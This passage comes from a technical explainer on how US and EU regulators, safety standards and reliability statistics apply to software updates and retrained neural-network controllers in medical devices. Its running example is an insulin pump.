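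Preuveneers tells Zorz that people work around security controls that get in their way, and that some hospital ward computers stay logged in for a whole shift because a delay could affect a patient. An assessor who accepts a compensating control in place of a patch should therefore ask who will maintain it and whether staff will keep it in place during a busy night shift.

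## Which updates need fresh approval

The FDA typically does not need to review routine security patches for a medical device before the manufacturer releases them, according to its 2016 guidance on devices already on the market. Retraining the neural network that controls a pump usually does need review first, because it changes the doses the pump delivers.

### Four questions about a software change

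US rules require a new 510(k) when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or when it makes a major change to the intended use. The manufacturer decides whether a change meets this test and records its reasons, which an FDA investigator can ask to see. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) turns the test into four questions for devices that came to market through the 510(k) or De Novo route:

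1. Does the change only strengthen security, with no other effect on the software or the device? If so, the manufacturer usually just documents it.
2. Does it only bring the device back to the specification that the FDA last cleared? If so, documentation is again usually enough.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control, or does it require a new or changed protection against such harm? If so, a new 510(k) is likely.
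4. Could it significantly affect clinical function or performance that is tied to the intended use? If so, a new 510(k) is likely.

Security-only changes need no fresh approval and can skip the questions after the first, because they are supposed to leave everything the FDA reviewed about the treatment unchanged. The manufacturer still has to check this by analysis and testing. If it finds that the change affects anything besides security, it must go on to the other questions.

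Improvements count as significant effects too. If the pump's manufacturer retrains the network to sharply reduce low glucose at night, it probably needs a new 510(k) even if it expects every wearer to benefit. Once a manufacturer concludes from its risk assessment that a change could significantly affect safety, it has to submit a 510(k), however well the tests go. If it decided not to submit one, a surprising test result can mean it has to reconsider.

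The FDA's examples show that similar changes can be treated differently. A surgical robot stops when two position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. If the manufacturer widens the permitted movement to avoid false stops, it needs a new 510(k), even if its own analysis found the wider limit safe. Calculating the movement more accurately while keeping the old limit does not by itself require one. In another example, an infusion pump's single blockage alarm is replaced by two, one for each side of the pump. This change needs a new 510(k), even though it sounds like an improvement, because it alters a protection against serious harm.

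The manufacturer must compare each new version with the one the FDA last cleared, because small changes can add up. Suppose that ten updates each raise the pump's average dose by 1%. Each looks minor beside the one before, but together they raise the dose by

$$1.01^{10} - 1 \approx 10.5\%$$

and the manufacturer has to judge the whole 10.5%. When only one change in a release needs clearance, the manufacturer can send out the others immediately if they work independently of it. This is another reason to keep the weights in a separate file, since a security patch then does not have to wait for the FDA to review new weights.

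### Controlled and uncontrolled risk

The 2016 guidance instead covers how urgently a manufacturer must deal with a vulnerability. It classes a risk as controlled if the remaining chance of patient harm is low enough to accept, and as uncontrolled otherwise. The manufacturer must choose one label based on how exploitable the flaw is and how severe the harm could be. A leak of private data does not count as patient harm for this purpose.

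The FDA illustrates controlled and uncontrolled risk with the same flaw, an unused communication port left open. The risk is controlled in a device whose design prevents anyone from loading unauthorised firmware remotely, because an attacker would need physical access. It is uncontrolled in a device where nothing prevents an attacker from loading firmware that compromises the device's safety.

Patches for controlled risks are routine updates. The manufacturer generally does not have to report them to the FDA as corrections, although for PMA devices it must include them in a periodic report. The manufacturer must fix an uncontrolled risk as quickly as possible and normally report it to the FDA. The FDA does not intend to enforce this reporting duty if the manufacturer knows of no deaths or serious injuries linked to the flaw, actively participates in an organisation that shares information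 about threats to medical devices, and meets two deadlines. Within 30 days it must tell users and have interim protections and a plan for the fix, and within 60 days it must distribute the fix.

The guidance tells manufacturers to check whether a fix for an uncontrolled risk needs a new submission as well as a report, so these fixes are not automatically exempt. The 2017 guidance also says that a change meant to significantly reduce a known risk probably needs a 510(k). However, in the FDA's own examples, manufacturers distribute emergency patches within 60 days, with no mention of prior clearance. The first of the four questions therefore seems to cover urgent security patches as well, as long as they have no side effects.

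### A patched encryption library

Suppose a flaw in the pump's encryption library lets someone within radio range forge a meal request. The attack is fairly easy and could kill the wearer, so the risk is uncontrolled. The supplier fixes the library without changing the encryption method.

The manufacturer runs its usual regression tests and confirms that the pump now rejects forged messages and still takes the same time to calculate doses. It tells wearers about the flaw within 30 days, perhaps advising them to turn off remote meal requests until the fix arrives. It also reports to the FDA unless it qualifies for an exemption. Nobody outside the company has to approve the patch. For a flaw in a function that the pump never calls, a line in the release notes might be enough.

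It is less clear whether replacing the encryption method requires a submission. The FDA's 2026 security guidance lists new encryption algorithms among changes that may affect cybersecurity and may require a submission. But in one of the 2017 examples, a manufacturer adds encryption and passcodes and only has to document the change. The two are compatible because the 2026 passage mainly describes what a required submission should contain. Manufacturers still use the 2017 questions to determine whether they have to submit.

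### A new operating system or compiler

The supplier of the pump's operating system ends support, so the manufacturer switches to a newer system. The manufacturer also has to use a newer compiler, the program that translates source code into processor instructions. The controller's 1,889 weights all stay the same.

Security may be the main reason for moving to a new operating system, but the 2017 guidance's first question, on changes made only for security, probably does not apply because the move can affect other functions. The 2016 guidance uses a change of operating system as its example of a security improvement that might have such effects. The 2017 guidance calls a switch of compiler an "infrastructure" change and a move to a new operating system an "architecture" change. Whether either needs a new 510(k) depends on the extent of the change, and major rewriting probably requires one.

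Rounding is easy to check. Say that the pump delivers insulin in steps of 0.05 units and that the new compiler changes the network's output by a millionth of a unit. Usually both versions round to the same step. They differ only when a boundary between steps happens to lie between the two outputs, which, if outputs are spread evenly, has a probability of

$$\frac{0.000001}{0.05} = 0.00002$$

The pump calculates 105,120 doses a year, so about two of them would change by one step. That is harmless, but the manufacturer should still run both versions in a closed-loop simulation to confirm that later doses correct the difference.

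The effect of a timing change depends more on the device. If the new operating system sometimes delays a calculation by a fifth of a second, the pump will hardly be affected, because it doses every five minutes. The pressure controller acts every tenth of a second and would miss two commands. Its engineers would need to measure the longest delay under heavy load, since the average could be acceptable even if some delays were too long.

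The pump's manufacturer therefore repeats the dose comparisons, simulations and timing tests, and retests the alarms and anything else that uses the operating system. If the change is limited and the tests confirm that performance is the same, the manufacturer documents its decision and tells wearers about the change in the release notes. If the manufacturer has rewritten large parts of the dosing program to fit the new system, it will probably need FDA clearance. The FDA advises manufacturers to discuss unclear cases with its reviewers. It also notes that changes to modular software are less likely to have unintended effects, so a manufacturer whose pump has a separate dosing module can more easily argue that the update doesn't need clearance.

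### New trained weights

The third update contains weights retrained on a year of wearers' data. The program that runs the network is unchanged, but the new weights change how the pump calculates doses. The FDA gives an infusion pump's motor control as an example of a "core algorithm", meaning one that contributes directly to the intended use, and lists delivery rate among the relevant performance specifications. A change that could significantly affect the doses or their clinical results probably needs a new 510(k).

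Retraining a neural network can alter every dose, so a manufacturer's argument that it only brings the pump back to its specification would be weak. Suppose the specification requires wearers to spend less than 4% of the time with low glucose, but a redesigned sensor has pushed the figure to 5%. New weights could bring it down again, which sounds like the second question, but they could also change doses that were fine before. When an engineer corrects a wrong bottle size in a program, one of the FDA's examples, the correction affects only the functions that use that number.

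The FDA must normally clear the pump's new network weights before the manufacturer distributes them, unless it has already authorised a plan that covers them. The manufacturer has to repeat nearly all the tests of the network, including tests on groups such as children, and redo any mathematical proofs about the old weights. It also tells wearers how the pump's performance has changed. If the old weights had caused injuries, the update would also count as correcting a faulty device, which has separate reporting rules.

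### Predetermined change control plans

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lists future changes to a device and the tests each must pass. The FDA authorises the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over these plans in December 2022. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for manufacturers, explains that the plans are optional and that the law allows them for every type of device, so a pump with a PID controller could have one too.

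FDA's current guidance for devices that use AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued on 18 August 2025. It recommends the same three parts for a plan as the December 2024 version, which describes them as follows.

In the **description of modifications**, the manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes, how often it expects to make them, and whether every device will receive the same version. For the pump, the manufacturer might plan to retrain the network on new data once a year, keep its inputs and two hidden layers, and send the same 1,889 new weights to all wearers.

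**Modification protocol.** This part explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the network, test the result and deliver the update. It must keep the test data away from the engineers who do the training, and set the pass mark in advance. The manufacturer has to compare the modified device with both the original and the version just before it, so that a series of small changes, such as ten of 1% each, doesn't add up unnoticed. Where software drives hardware, the tests should cover the hardware too. For the pump, that means measuring the insulin it delivers.

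In the impact assessment, the manufacturer describes the benefits and risks of each change, how the tests address those risks, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

Under the guidance, three kinds of change may be suitable for a plan: better performance through retraining, new or different inputs, and some changes in use, such as support for a subgroup of existing patients after training on more of their data. A plan can also include an updated operating system, but not a change to the intended use. Most changes to the indications for use, which state the condition and patients a device is for, are unsuitable because the FDA cannot easily judge them in advance. The pump's manufacturer could use a plan to improve dosing for teenagers if the pump is already cleared for them, but probably not to add pregnant women.

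One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a hospital monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer retrains the model to give fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within an agreed margin, and needs no new submission. In a second version, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, but the agreed update plan contained no method for testing it, so a new submission is necessary.

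The same guidance does not rule out automatic changes, including those made by a device that keeps learning during use or adapts to one patient. The FDA will consider them case by case, suggests firm limits on how far they can go, and recommends discussing them with the agency early. A plan for adapting the pump's weights might therefore limit how much any dose can differ from the dose the factory version would give. Adapting the weights to each wearer is much harder to justify than an annual update, because the manufacturer cannot test each wearer's network before the pump uses it.

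The guidance does not state how many devices have an authorised plan, only that most of the submissions with plans that the FDA has reviewed involved machine learning. Its six examples are all hypothetical, and the closest to a controller is software for ventilator settings, so it gives no evidence that the FDA has authorised a plan for a learned controller. Public records should be enough to count the plans, since the FDA refers to each one in the device's authorisation letter and recommends describing it in the public summary.

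### When a retrained network fails its test

An acceptance test for the pump could limit how much extra time wearers spend with low glucose. Let $\bar d$ be the average increase compared with the original network, $s$ the spread between people, $n$ the number of people and $\delta$ the largest acceptable increase. The network passes, with 95% confidence, if

$$\bar d + 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} < \delta$$

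Suppose, for illustration, that $\delta$ is 0.5 percentage points, $s$ is 2 points and $\bar d$ is 0.3 points. With 100 people the left side is about 0.63, so the network fails even though the average increase is below the limit. With 400 people the left side is about 0.46, and the network passes. The manufacturer's plan therefore has to fix the number of people as well as the limit.

Finding those people is harder for a controller than for a monitor. The hospital monitor's manufacturer can run a new model on old recordings and count the false alarms. Old recordings from the pump show what glucose did after the old doses, not what it would have done after the new ones, so the pump's manufacturer has to use a simulator or a clinical trial. A simulator can supply 10,000 virtual patients, which makes the statistical margin tiny, but the result is only as good as the simulator's model of the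 body. The FDA asks manufacturers whether testing on a database is enough to address the risks of a change, and for new dosing weights it generally isn't.

If the network fails the test, the manufacturer must record the failure and keep the old weights on wearers' devices. The manufacturer can repeat the test only if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted file. Releasing the new weights anyway departs from the plan, which generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can seize it or go to court.

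Training another network and trying again is more of a grey area. Suppose the test wrongly passes an unacceptable network 5% of the time. If the manufacturer tests five unacceptable networks and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

Reusing the same test data creates another problem, because engineers gradually learn what scores well on it. Under the guidance, the manufacturer should explain how it will prevent this, but there is no limit on the number of attempts. A good plan for the pump would set a limit or require new test data for each attempt.

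### Whether new weights affect security

The FDA's 2026 security guidance gives examples of changes that are unlikely to affect cybersecurity, such as a change to an algorithm that leaves the architecture, software structure and connectivity unchanged. New weights seem to fit this description because they don't open ports or add components.

The statement reduces the security documents that go into a submission but does not exempt anyone from making one. Instead of sending a full new set of threat models and test reports, the manufacturer can refer to its earlier plan for handling vulnerabilities, say whether any critical ones remain and how it fixed others, and provide a software bill of materials (SBOM).

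This is sensible for most algorithms and for most of what a security reviewer checks. New weights don't make the pump's pairing process any more or less secure, for example. But they can change the damage from a successful attack. Suppose an attacker imitates the glucose sensor and sends a false reading of 300 mg/dL, which is very high. The old network responds with one unit of insulin and the new one with three. The attack is now much more dangerous, though no easier to carry out, and a risk that the manufacturer had rated as controlled might no longer be controlled.

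Retraining also brings in new data, which someone could have tampered with. In its guidance on change plans, the FDA asks how manufacturers will prevent the malicious addition or deletion of data. The statement in the security guidance is therefore too broad for a learned controller. A manufacturer does not need to repeat its penetration test of the radio for every set of weights, but it should feed the new network the false readings from its threat model and update the severity ratings. This is particularly important under a PCCP, because the FDA receives no submission in which a reviewer might ask about it.

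### European tests for a substantial change

European laws use similar terms for somewhat different tests:

| Law | Change that triggers a new assessment or new duties | Allowance for planned changes |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | Could affect the safety and performance of a class III device or its conditions of use | No general one |
| AI Act | Affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose | Yes, if the first assessment covered the change |
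| Machinery Regulation | Creates a hazard or increases a risk, so that the machine needs certain new protective measures | Yes, if the manufacturer foresaw or planned the change |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the intended purpose | Not in the definition |

The AI Act allows planned changes in much the same way as a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). If a high-risk system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical file are not substantial modifications. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes planned in the first assessment, so planned annual retraining of a model whose weights are otherwise frozen should be exempt too.

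The pump is a class III medical device, and the notified body that certified it must approve changes that could affect its safety or performance. New weights clearly could, so a manufacturer whose retraining plan satisfies the AI Act might still need approval under the Medical Device Regulation for each new set of weights. A new operating system might also need approval, depending on its effects. A patch to the encryption library normally would not if dosing stays the same.

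Pump models sold before August 2028 lose their exemption if their design changes significantly, which the AI Act's recitals treat as equivalent to a substantial modification. Because these older pumps never had a first assessment under the Act, their manufacturers had no obvious place to set out planned changes in advance. The first retraining after August 2028 could therefore bring a pump under the full rules, even if the manufacturer had described that retraining years earlier in a plan for the FDA.

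Under the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act, security updates to the pressure controller that reduce risk and keep its intended purpose are generally not substantial modifications. The Machinery Regulation's test is harder to meet than the others because it requires both an increase in risk and a need for new protective measures. If a plant's own engineers retrain the network and this amounts to a substantial modification, the plant can take on the manufacturer's legal duties.

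### Arguments over how much the plans should allow

The main argument that PCCPs are too permissive is that the FDA approves a method before anyone has seen its results. The manufacturer later runs the test, decides whether the network has passed and profits from releasing it. The FDA says it does not intend to reassess changes that followed the plan when it reviews later submissions. If the pump's simulator underestimates how strongly exercise lowers glucose, every annual update could pass the same flawed test.

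Supporters can reply that the manufacturer must still produce the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA, and keep it for inspectors. Under the plan, the manufacturer must also commit to a pass mark before it knows the result, which an ordinary 510(k) does not necessarily require. This is an advantage, but it depends on the FDA having judged the test correctly when it authorised the plan.

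Manufacturers have more often wanted the plans to permit more changes. According to the FDA, commenters on the draft guidance requested additional types of change, and the agency added some. A plan can only cover problems that the manufacturer foresaw. If wearers who fast for religious reasons have repeated low blood sugar, and fixing this requires a new input and a test that the plan does not contain, the manufacturer needs a new submission, and those wearers remain at risk in the meantime. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too. The delay can be short, as the FDA cleared the twiist system in under a month, but a manufacturer cannot count on that.

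An unnecessary 510(k) takes time, but a bad set of weights could reach all 10,000 wearers in one update, so too little review is the more serious concern for a learned controller. A narrow plan with annual retraining, a fixed network design and a test that includes real patients seems reasonable. The plan should also specify what would make the manufacturer withdraw an update. In its guidance, the FDA asks whether there are criteria for returning devices to a previous version "if applicable", and such criteria clearly apply to a pump that doses people in their sleep.

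## Safety standards and how much testing can show

Most of the tests in a premarket submission or a change plan follow standards written for ordinary software, mainly IEC 61508 in industry and IEC 62304 for software in medical devices. Both rely on careful development to keep mistakes out of the code, and on reviews and tests to catch most of the rest. A learned controller's code is short and easy to check, but the dangerous mistakes are more likely to be in its weights.

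### Evidence for ordinary control software

Suppose the pump ran a hand-written dosing program with the requirement "stop insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL". An assessor could follow that requirement to a part of the design, then to particular lines of code, and then to the test that checks them. This is called traceability. The assessor could also trace each line of code back to a requirement, and any line that served none would need an explanation.

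IEC 62304 divides this work into processes. According to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical device makers, they cover planning, requirements, design, unit testing, system testing, release, maintenance, version control and the handling of reported problems. How much a manufacturer must do depends on the software's safety class: A if a failure cannot injure anyone, B if it could cause a minor injury, and C if it could cause a serious injury or death. The standard sets no maximum failure rate. When choosing the class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail, so the pump's dosing software is in class C unless some protection outside the software removes enough of the risk.

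IEC 61508 lists techniques, such as design reviews and checks of the worst-case running time, and recommends more of them at higher safety integrity levels. It measures some tests by how much of the program they execute. Statement coverage means the tests run every line at least once. Branch coverage means they take every decision both ways, so that "if glucose is below 70" is true in one test and false in another. The standard highly recommends full branch coverage at its two highest levels.

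### How a wrong network can pass branch coverage

The program that runs the pump's network multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the results and, in a common design, replaces any negative sum with zero. It runs the same few lines of code 64 times, once for each hidden unit. The only real branch in this code is the check for a negative sum. A typical dose calculation produces both negative and non-negative sums, so a single test can achieve 100% branch coverage.

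A toy network with one unit shows how little that means. Let $g$ be glucose in mg/dL, and let the dose in units be

$$u = \max(0,\; w g + b)$$

| Weights | Dose at 50 mg/dL | Dose at 250 mg/dL | Branch coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w = 0.01$, $b = -1$ | 0 | 1.5 | 100% |
| $w = -0.01$, $b = 2$ | 1.5 | 0 | 100% |

The second network gives insulin when glucose is dangerously low and withholds it when glucose is high. Both networks run the same code, which contains only one decision, and the same two tests exercise both outcomes of that decision.

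A tester who compared these doses with the correct ones would notice the problem at once. With the real network, the tester has to choose which inputs to test. The network has 24 inputs, and testing every combination of only ten values for each would take $10^{24}$ tests. Testing every combination of active and inactive units would take up to $2^{64}$ tests, which at a million tests a second is more than 500,000 years, although many of those combinations can never occur.

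Branch coverage works better for hand-written software because the structure of the code roughly matches the structure of the problem. A programmer writes a branch for low glucose because low glucose needs different treatment, so testing every branch also tests every situation the programmer thought of. Most models trained on data lack this correspondence, according to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions that the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) has adopted as an Indian standard.

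Requirements are also harder to trace, because none of the 1,889 weights corresponds specifically to the requirement about 70 mg/dL. Engineers cannot fix one hazard separately from the others, because retraining can change every dose.

Engineers can still trace requirements to test data. As the Bureau of Indian Standards edition describes, developers first check that the data include every dangerous scenario from the hazard analysis. They then check that the data cover the reasonable variations of each scenario with enough varied examples, and that the network's output stays stable under small changes to the input. For the pump, one scenario might be exercise after a meal, with variations in the size of the meal, the type of exercise and the time between them.

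Reinforcement learning makes testing harder because often nobody knows the correct dose for a test case. The technical report suggests comparing the network with a well-tested alternative. For the pump, this could be an MPC controller, and engineers would investigate any case where the two doses differed widely. The comparison is weaker if both controllers were built from the same data, because they may share the same gaps.

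### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL), which sets how rarely the function may fail dangerously. For a function that operates continuously or often, the limit is on the rate of dangerous failures per hour. For one that acts less than about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the limit is on the probability that it fails when it has to act.

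| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Pilz's *IEC 62061* gives the same hourly ranges for SIL 1 to 3 in a related machinery standard and applies them to random hardware failures. Hardware wears out, so an engineer can estimate its failure rate from the failure history of its parts. A software mistake is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. IEC 61508 therefore normally requires stricter software development methods at higher levels, rather than a count of failures to prove that the code fails less than once in ten million hours.

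The strict methods apply well to the program that runs a learned controller's neural network but poorly to the network's weights, so an assessor has more reason to want a measured failure rate. Medical devices do not have SILs, but the same failure-rate ranges are a useful reference for the pump.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469

The standards themselves have had little to offer on AI. Some explicitly forbid it in safety functions, as ISO/IEC (2024) notes in TR 5469. The technical report gives an example of a classification scheme with two scales. One describes what the AI does:

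| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | Recognises runaway pressure and shuts the process down |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but cannot make its decisions automatically | Checks a pressure sensor for faults |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Helps write the shutdown program |
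| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | Helps write the program that checks the sensor |
| C | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | Controls pressure, and so affects how often the relief valve opens |
| D | Separated so well that it cannot affect the safety function | Predicts steam use on an isolated computer |

The invented pressure controller is at level C. The pump is harder to classify because the technical report is written for industrial safety systems, but A1 is probably the nearest level, since nothing outside the network corrects a bad dose.

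The other scale describes how well existing methods fit. In Class I, developers can use existing safety standards as they are. In Class II, those standards are insufficient, but developers can identify additional methods that together provide the necessary safety. In Class III, no adequate methods are known. One product can contain components from several classes. In the pump, the code library that multiplies the network's weights would be Class I, while the trained network would be Class II or III.

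A trained controller can still be in Class I. If a machine-learning program chooses the three constants of a PID controller, an engineer can examine them afterwards and apply the usual standards. An engineer can't check a controller this way when it has too many numbers and each means too little on its own.

In the example scheme, Class III technology is acceptable only at level D. Levels A1 to C also require training to finish before use, which would rule out a pump that keeps adapting its weights to the wearer. According to the technical report, continued learning undermines earlier tests because the controller's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested.

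The line between Classes II and III is vague. It depends on whether adequate methods exist, and for a neural network that is usually what the vendor and the assessor disagree about. There is a reasonable case for putting a frozen network with 24 inputs and 1,889 weights in Class II, since engineers can at least analyse it in detail. The case is much weaker for a network with millions of weights that processes camera images.

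### TS 22440 and the new editions

TR 5469 contains no requirements that an assessor could enforce. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* says that a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the three-part series. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as requirements for use with existing safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance, and Part 3 gives worked examples. According to ISO/IEC, Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The series is not complete, and it is unclear how far Parts 1 and 2 have got.

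The delay matters because the third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. The final vote on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) lists a clarification about AI among the main changes to its scope. The draft in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* covers Class I software directly, but Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It applies SILs to the hardware that runs Class III software, but not to the software itself. If the final edition keeps this arrangement and is published before TS 22440, a vendor with a Class II shutdown network will have a standard that depends on an unfinished document.

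The revised standard for medical software will take longer. The Johner Institute reports that a 2025 draft of the second edition of IEC 62304 drew almost 1,500 comments, and that publication may slip to 2029. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), the draft replaces classes A, B and C with two levels of rigour, and level II covers both B and C. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) reports that the July 2026 draft puts its AI guidance in an annex that adds no new mandatory requirements. The pump's manufacturer will probably have to work out for itself how to apply the current edition to trained weights.

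### Criticality levels in aviation

Aviation has gone further in applying existing rules to learned components. It grades software from level E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to level A, where a failure could be catastrophic. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned components have fitted conventional development processes up to level C for selected uses, such as a system that recognises runway signs. Level C covers failures that noticeably reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload. Levels A and B need additional methods made for AI. If a similar boundary applied to medicine, the pump would also need additional methods, since a bad dose can kill.

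The same researchers, all at the German Aerospace Center, also found a case in which testing can be complete. They trained networks to imitate large tables of collision-avoidance advice, then checked the networks at every point in the tables. The best designs gave the right answer for at least 97% of the entries, and a small additional table corrected the rest. This works because the original tables contain the right answer for every point and a computer can check them all. The pump has no such table, and its 24 inputs have far too many combinations to check. Even for the aircraft system, the check covers only the points in the tables, not the values between them.

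### The no-failure rule

When testing everything is impossible, engineers can run a controller for a long time and count its failures. Suppose it fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability that it runs for $T$ hours without failing is

$$P(0 \text{ failures}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

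$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda T = \ln 20 \approx 3.0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

If a controller runs for $T$ hours without a dangerous failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its true rate of dangerous failures is below $3/T$, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. To show a rate below one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, the upper limit for SIL 3, they need $3 / 10^{-7}$ = 30 million hours without a dangerous failure.

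| Upper limit | Failure-free hours needed | One device | 10,000 devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1, $10^{-5}$ per hour | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
| SIL 2, $10^{-6}$ per hour | 3 million | 340 years | 12.5 days |
| SIL 3, $10^{-7}$ per hour | 30 million | 3,400 years | 125 days |
| SIL 4, $10^{-8}$ per hour | 300 million | 34,000 years | 3.4 years |

A manufacturer that does not yet have permission to sell its pump does not have the 10,000 wearers who would make SIL 3 look achievable. The trial would also expose those wearers to the risk it was measuring. If the true failure rate were exactly at the limit, the expected number of dangerous failures during the 125 days would be three.

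A good controller can also fail the test by bad luck. One with a failure rate of $10^{-8}$ per hour, a tenth of the SIL 3 limit, would have an expected 0.3 failures in 30 million hours, and would complete only about 74% of such trials without a failure. After a single failure, the required total rises to roughly 47 million hours, or 198 days for the same fleet.

The rule is much easier to meet for functions that rarely act. A shutdown network needs 3,000 successful shutdowns in a row to show a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, the upper limit for SIL 3 on demand. Engineers could run that many in a simulator in an afternoon, but the results would be valid only if the simulated emergencies resembled real ones.

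### Assumptions behind the count

Ten thousand pumps running the same program are not fully independent tests, because they share its faults. If the firmware mishandles the change to winter time, a test from May to early September would miss the fault, and all the pumps would fail on the same night in October. Running many devices for a short time also misses faults that take longer to appear. A signed 32-bit counter that adds one every hundredth of a second overflows after about 248 days. Ten thousand pumps tested for 125 days would log 30 million hours without any of them running long enough to reach the overflow.

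Representative use is harder to guarantee. Suppose endurance athletes account for 1% of the hours that people will wear the pump, but none joined the test. If the network fails once in 10,000 hours for them and never for anyone else, the overall rate is

$$0.01 \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-6} \text{ per hour}$$

This average rate is ten times the SIL 3 limit, and the test could not have detected it. The average also understates the risk to the athletes, whose own rate is a hundred times higher.

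Someone also has to notice and report each failure. A wearer who wakes with low glucose may blame dinner and report nothing. If the manufacturer hears of only half the dangerous failures, it needs twice as many hours, or 250 days with 10,000 pumps. The dose log helps because engineers can search it for bad doses that nobody reported.

The software, including the network's weights, must also stay the same while the hours are counted. If each pump adapts its weights to its wearer, the total hours show only how 10,000 different controllers perform on average, and one person's controller could be much worse than the rest.

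### What an update does to the count

Under a strict reading of the rule, the count restarts whenever the software changes. With updates every six months, a manufacturer with 10,000 pumps would need 125 days to collect the required hours and could rely on them for less than two months before the next release. A manufacturer with 1,000 pumps would need more than three years for each version, so it would never collect enough hours before the next update.

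Restarting the count of test hours from zero is too strict for some updates. If a Bluetooth patch is shown to leave every dose and its timing unchanged, the hours logged before the patch are still good evidence about dosing, but not about the radio.

The old network's record does not automatically carry over to new weights, even when they seem to change little. Suppose the retrained network gives the same dose as the old one in 99% of situations that wearers encounter. The pump calculates 12 doses an hour, so a wearer would get a changed dose about every eight hours. The old record covers none of those changed doses. Engineers would have to argue separately that each change is harmless, for example because the doses differ by less than the pump's smallest step.

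This means that frequent retraining loses evidence as well as taking engineering time. An annual update that slightly improves average glucose may not be worth losing 30 million hours of experience with the old weights. A manufacturer that wants to retrain should have to argue that the improvement justifies the loss.

### Bayesian replies

The 95% in the no-failure rule describes how reliably the test would expose a controller whose failure rate is above the limit, not the probability that the controller is safe. The rule also does not include evidence of good engineering done before the test. Bayesian statisticians start with a probability based on earlier evidence and update it as the test hours accumulate.

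If they start with no preference between failure rates, the result is the same $3/T$. The same assumption gives a less comfortable figure for the future. After $T$ hours without a failure, the probability of another $t$ hours without one is

$$\frac{T}{T+t}$$

so a fleet that has just completed 30 million clean hours has only a 50% chance of completing the next 30 million. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two researchers in software reliability, made this argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), and doubted that testing could ever support very low failure rates without strong evidence of other kinds.

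Strong earlier evidence does shorten the test. Suppose the controller either never fails or fails at exactly $10^{-7}$ per hour, and that engineers give probability $p$ to the first possibility. After $T$ clean hours, the probability that they have the bad controller is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,e^{-\lambda T}}{(1-p)\,e^{-\lambda T} + p}$$

With $p$ = 95%, this is already 5% before any testing, so no test is needed. With $p$ = 90%, it falls to 5% after about 7.5 million hours, or 31 days with 10,000 pumps. With $p$ = 50%, it takes about 29 million hours, almost as long as the ordinary rule requires.

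The company then has to show where $p$ came from. For a hand-written program, it might point to twenty earlier products developed in the same way with few faults. Hardly any company has such a history for learned controllers. A Bayesian approach can still be useful when a controller's weights are updated. If an assessor agreed to count each hour on the old weights as a tenth of an hour on the new ones, 30 million old hours would count as 3 million, and the new test would shrink from 125 days to about 113. The saving is small, and the one-tenth figure would itself need justification.

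### A statistical certificate

Another response is to replace hours of use with computed samples. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate in two stages. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability, $\delta$, and the range of disturbances the system must withstand. Then the developer uses two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA, to estimate an upper limit on the failure probability and compares that limit with $\delta$.

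RoMA makes many small random changes to one input and records the highest score the network gives any wrong answer after each change. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution and rescales them if they do not. It then uses the fitted distribution to calculate how often a random change would produce an error. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. Neither method needs access to the network's weights.

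The authority can divide its limit among different disturbances by how often each occurs:

$$P_{\text{total}} \approx \sum_i \omega_i\, P(\text{failure} \mid \varepsilon_i) \le \delta$$

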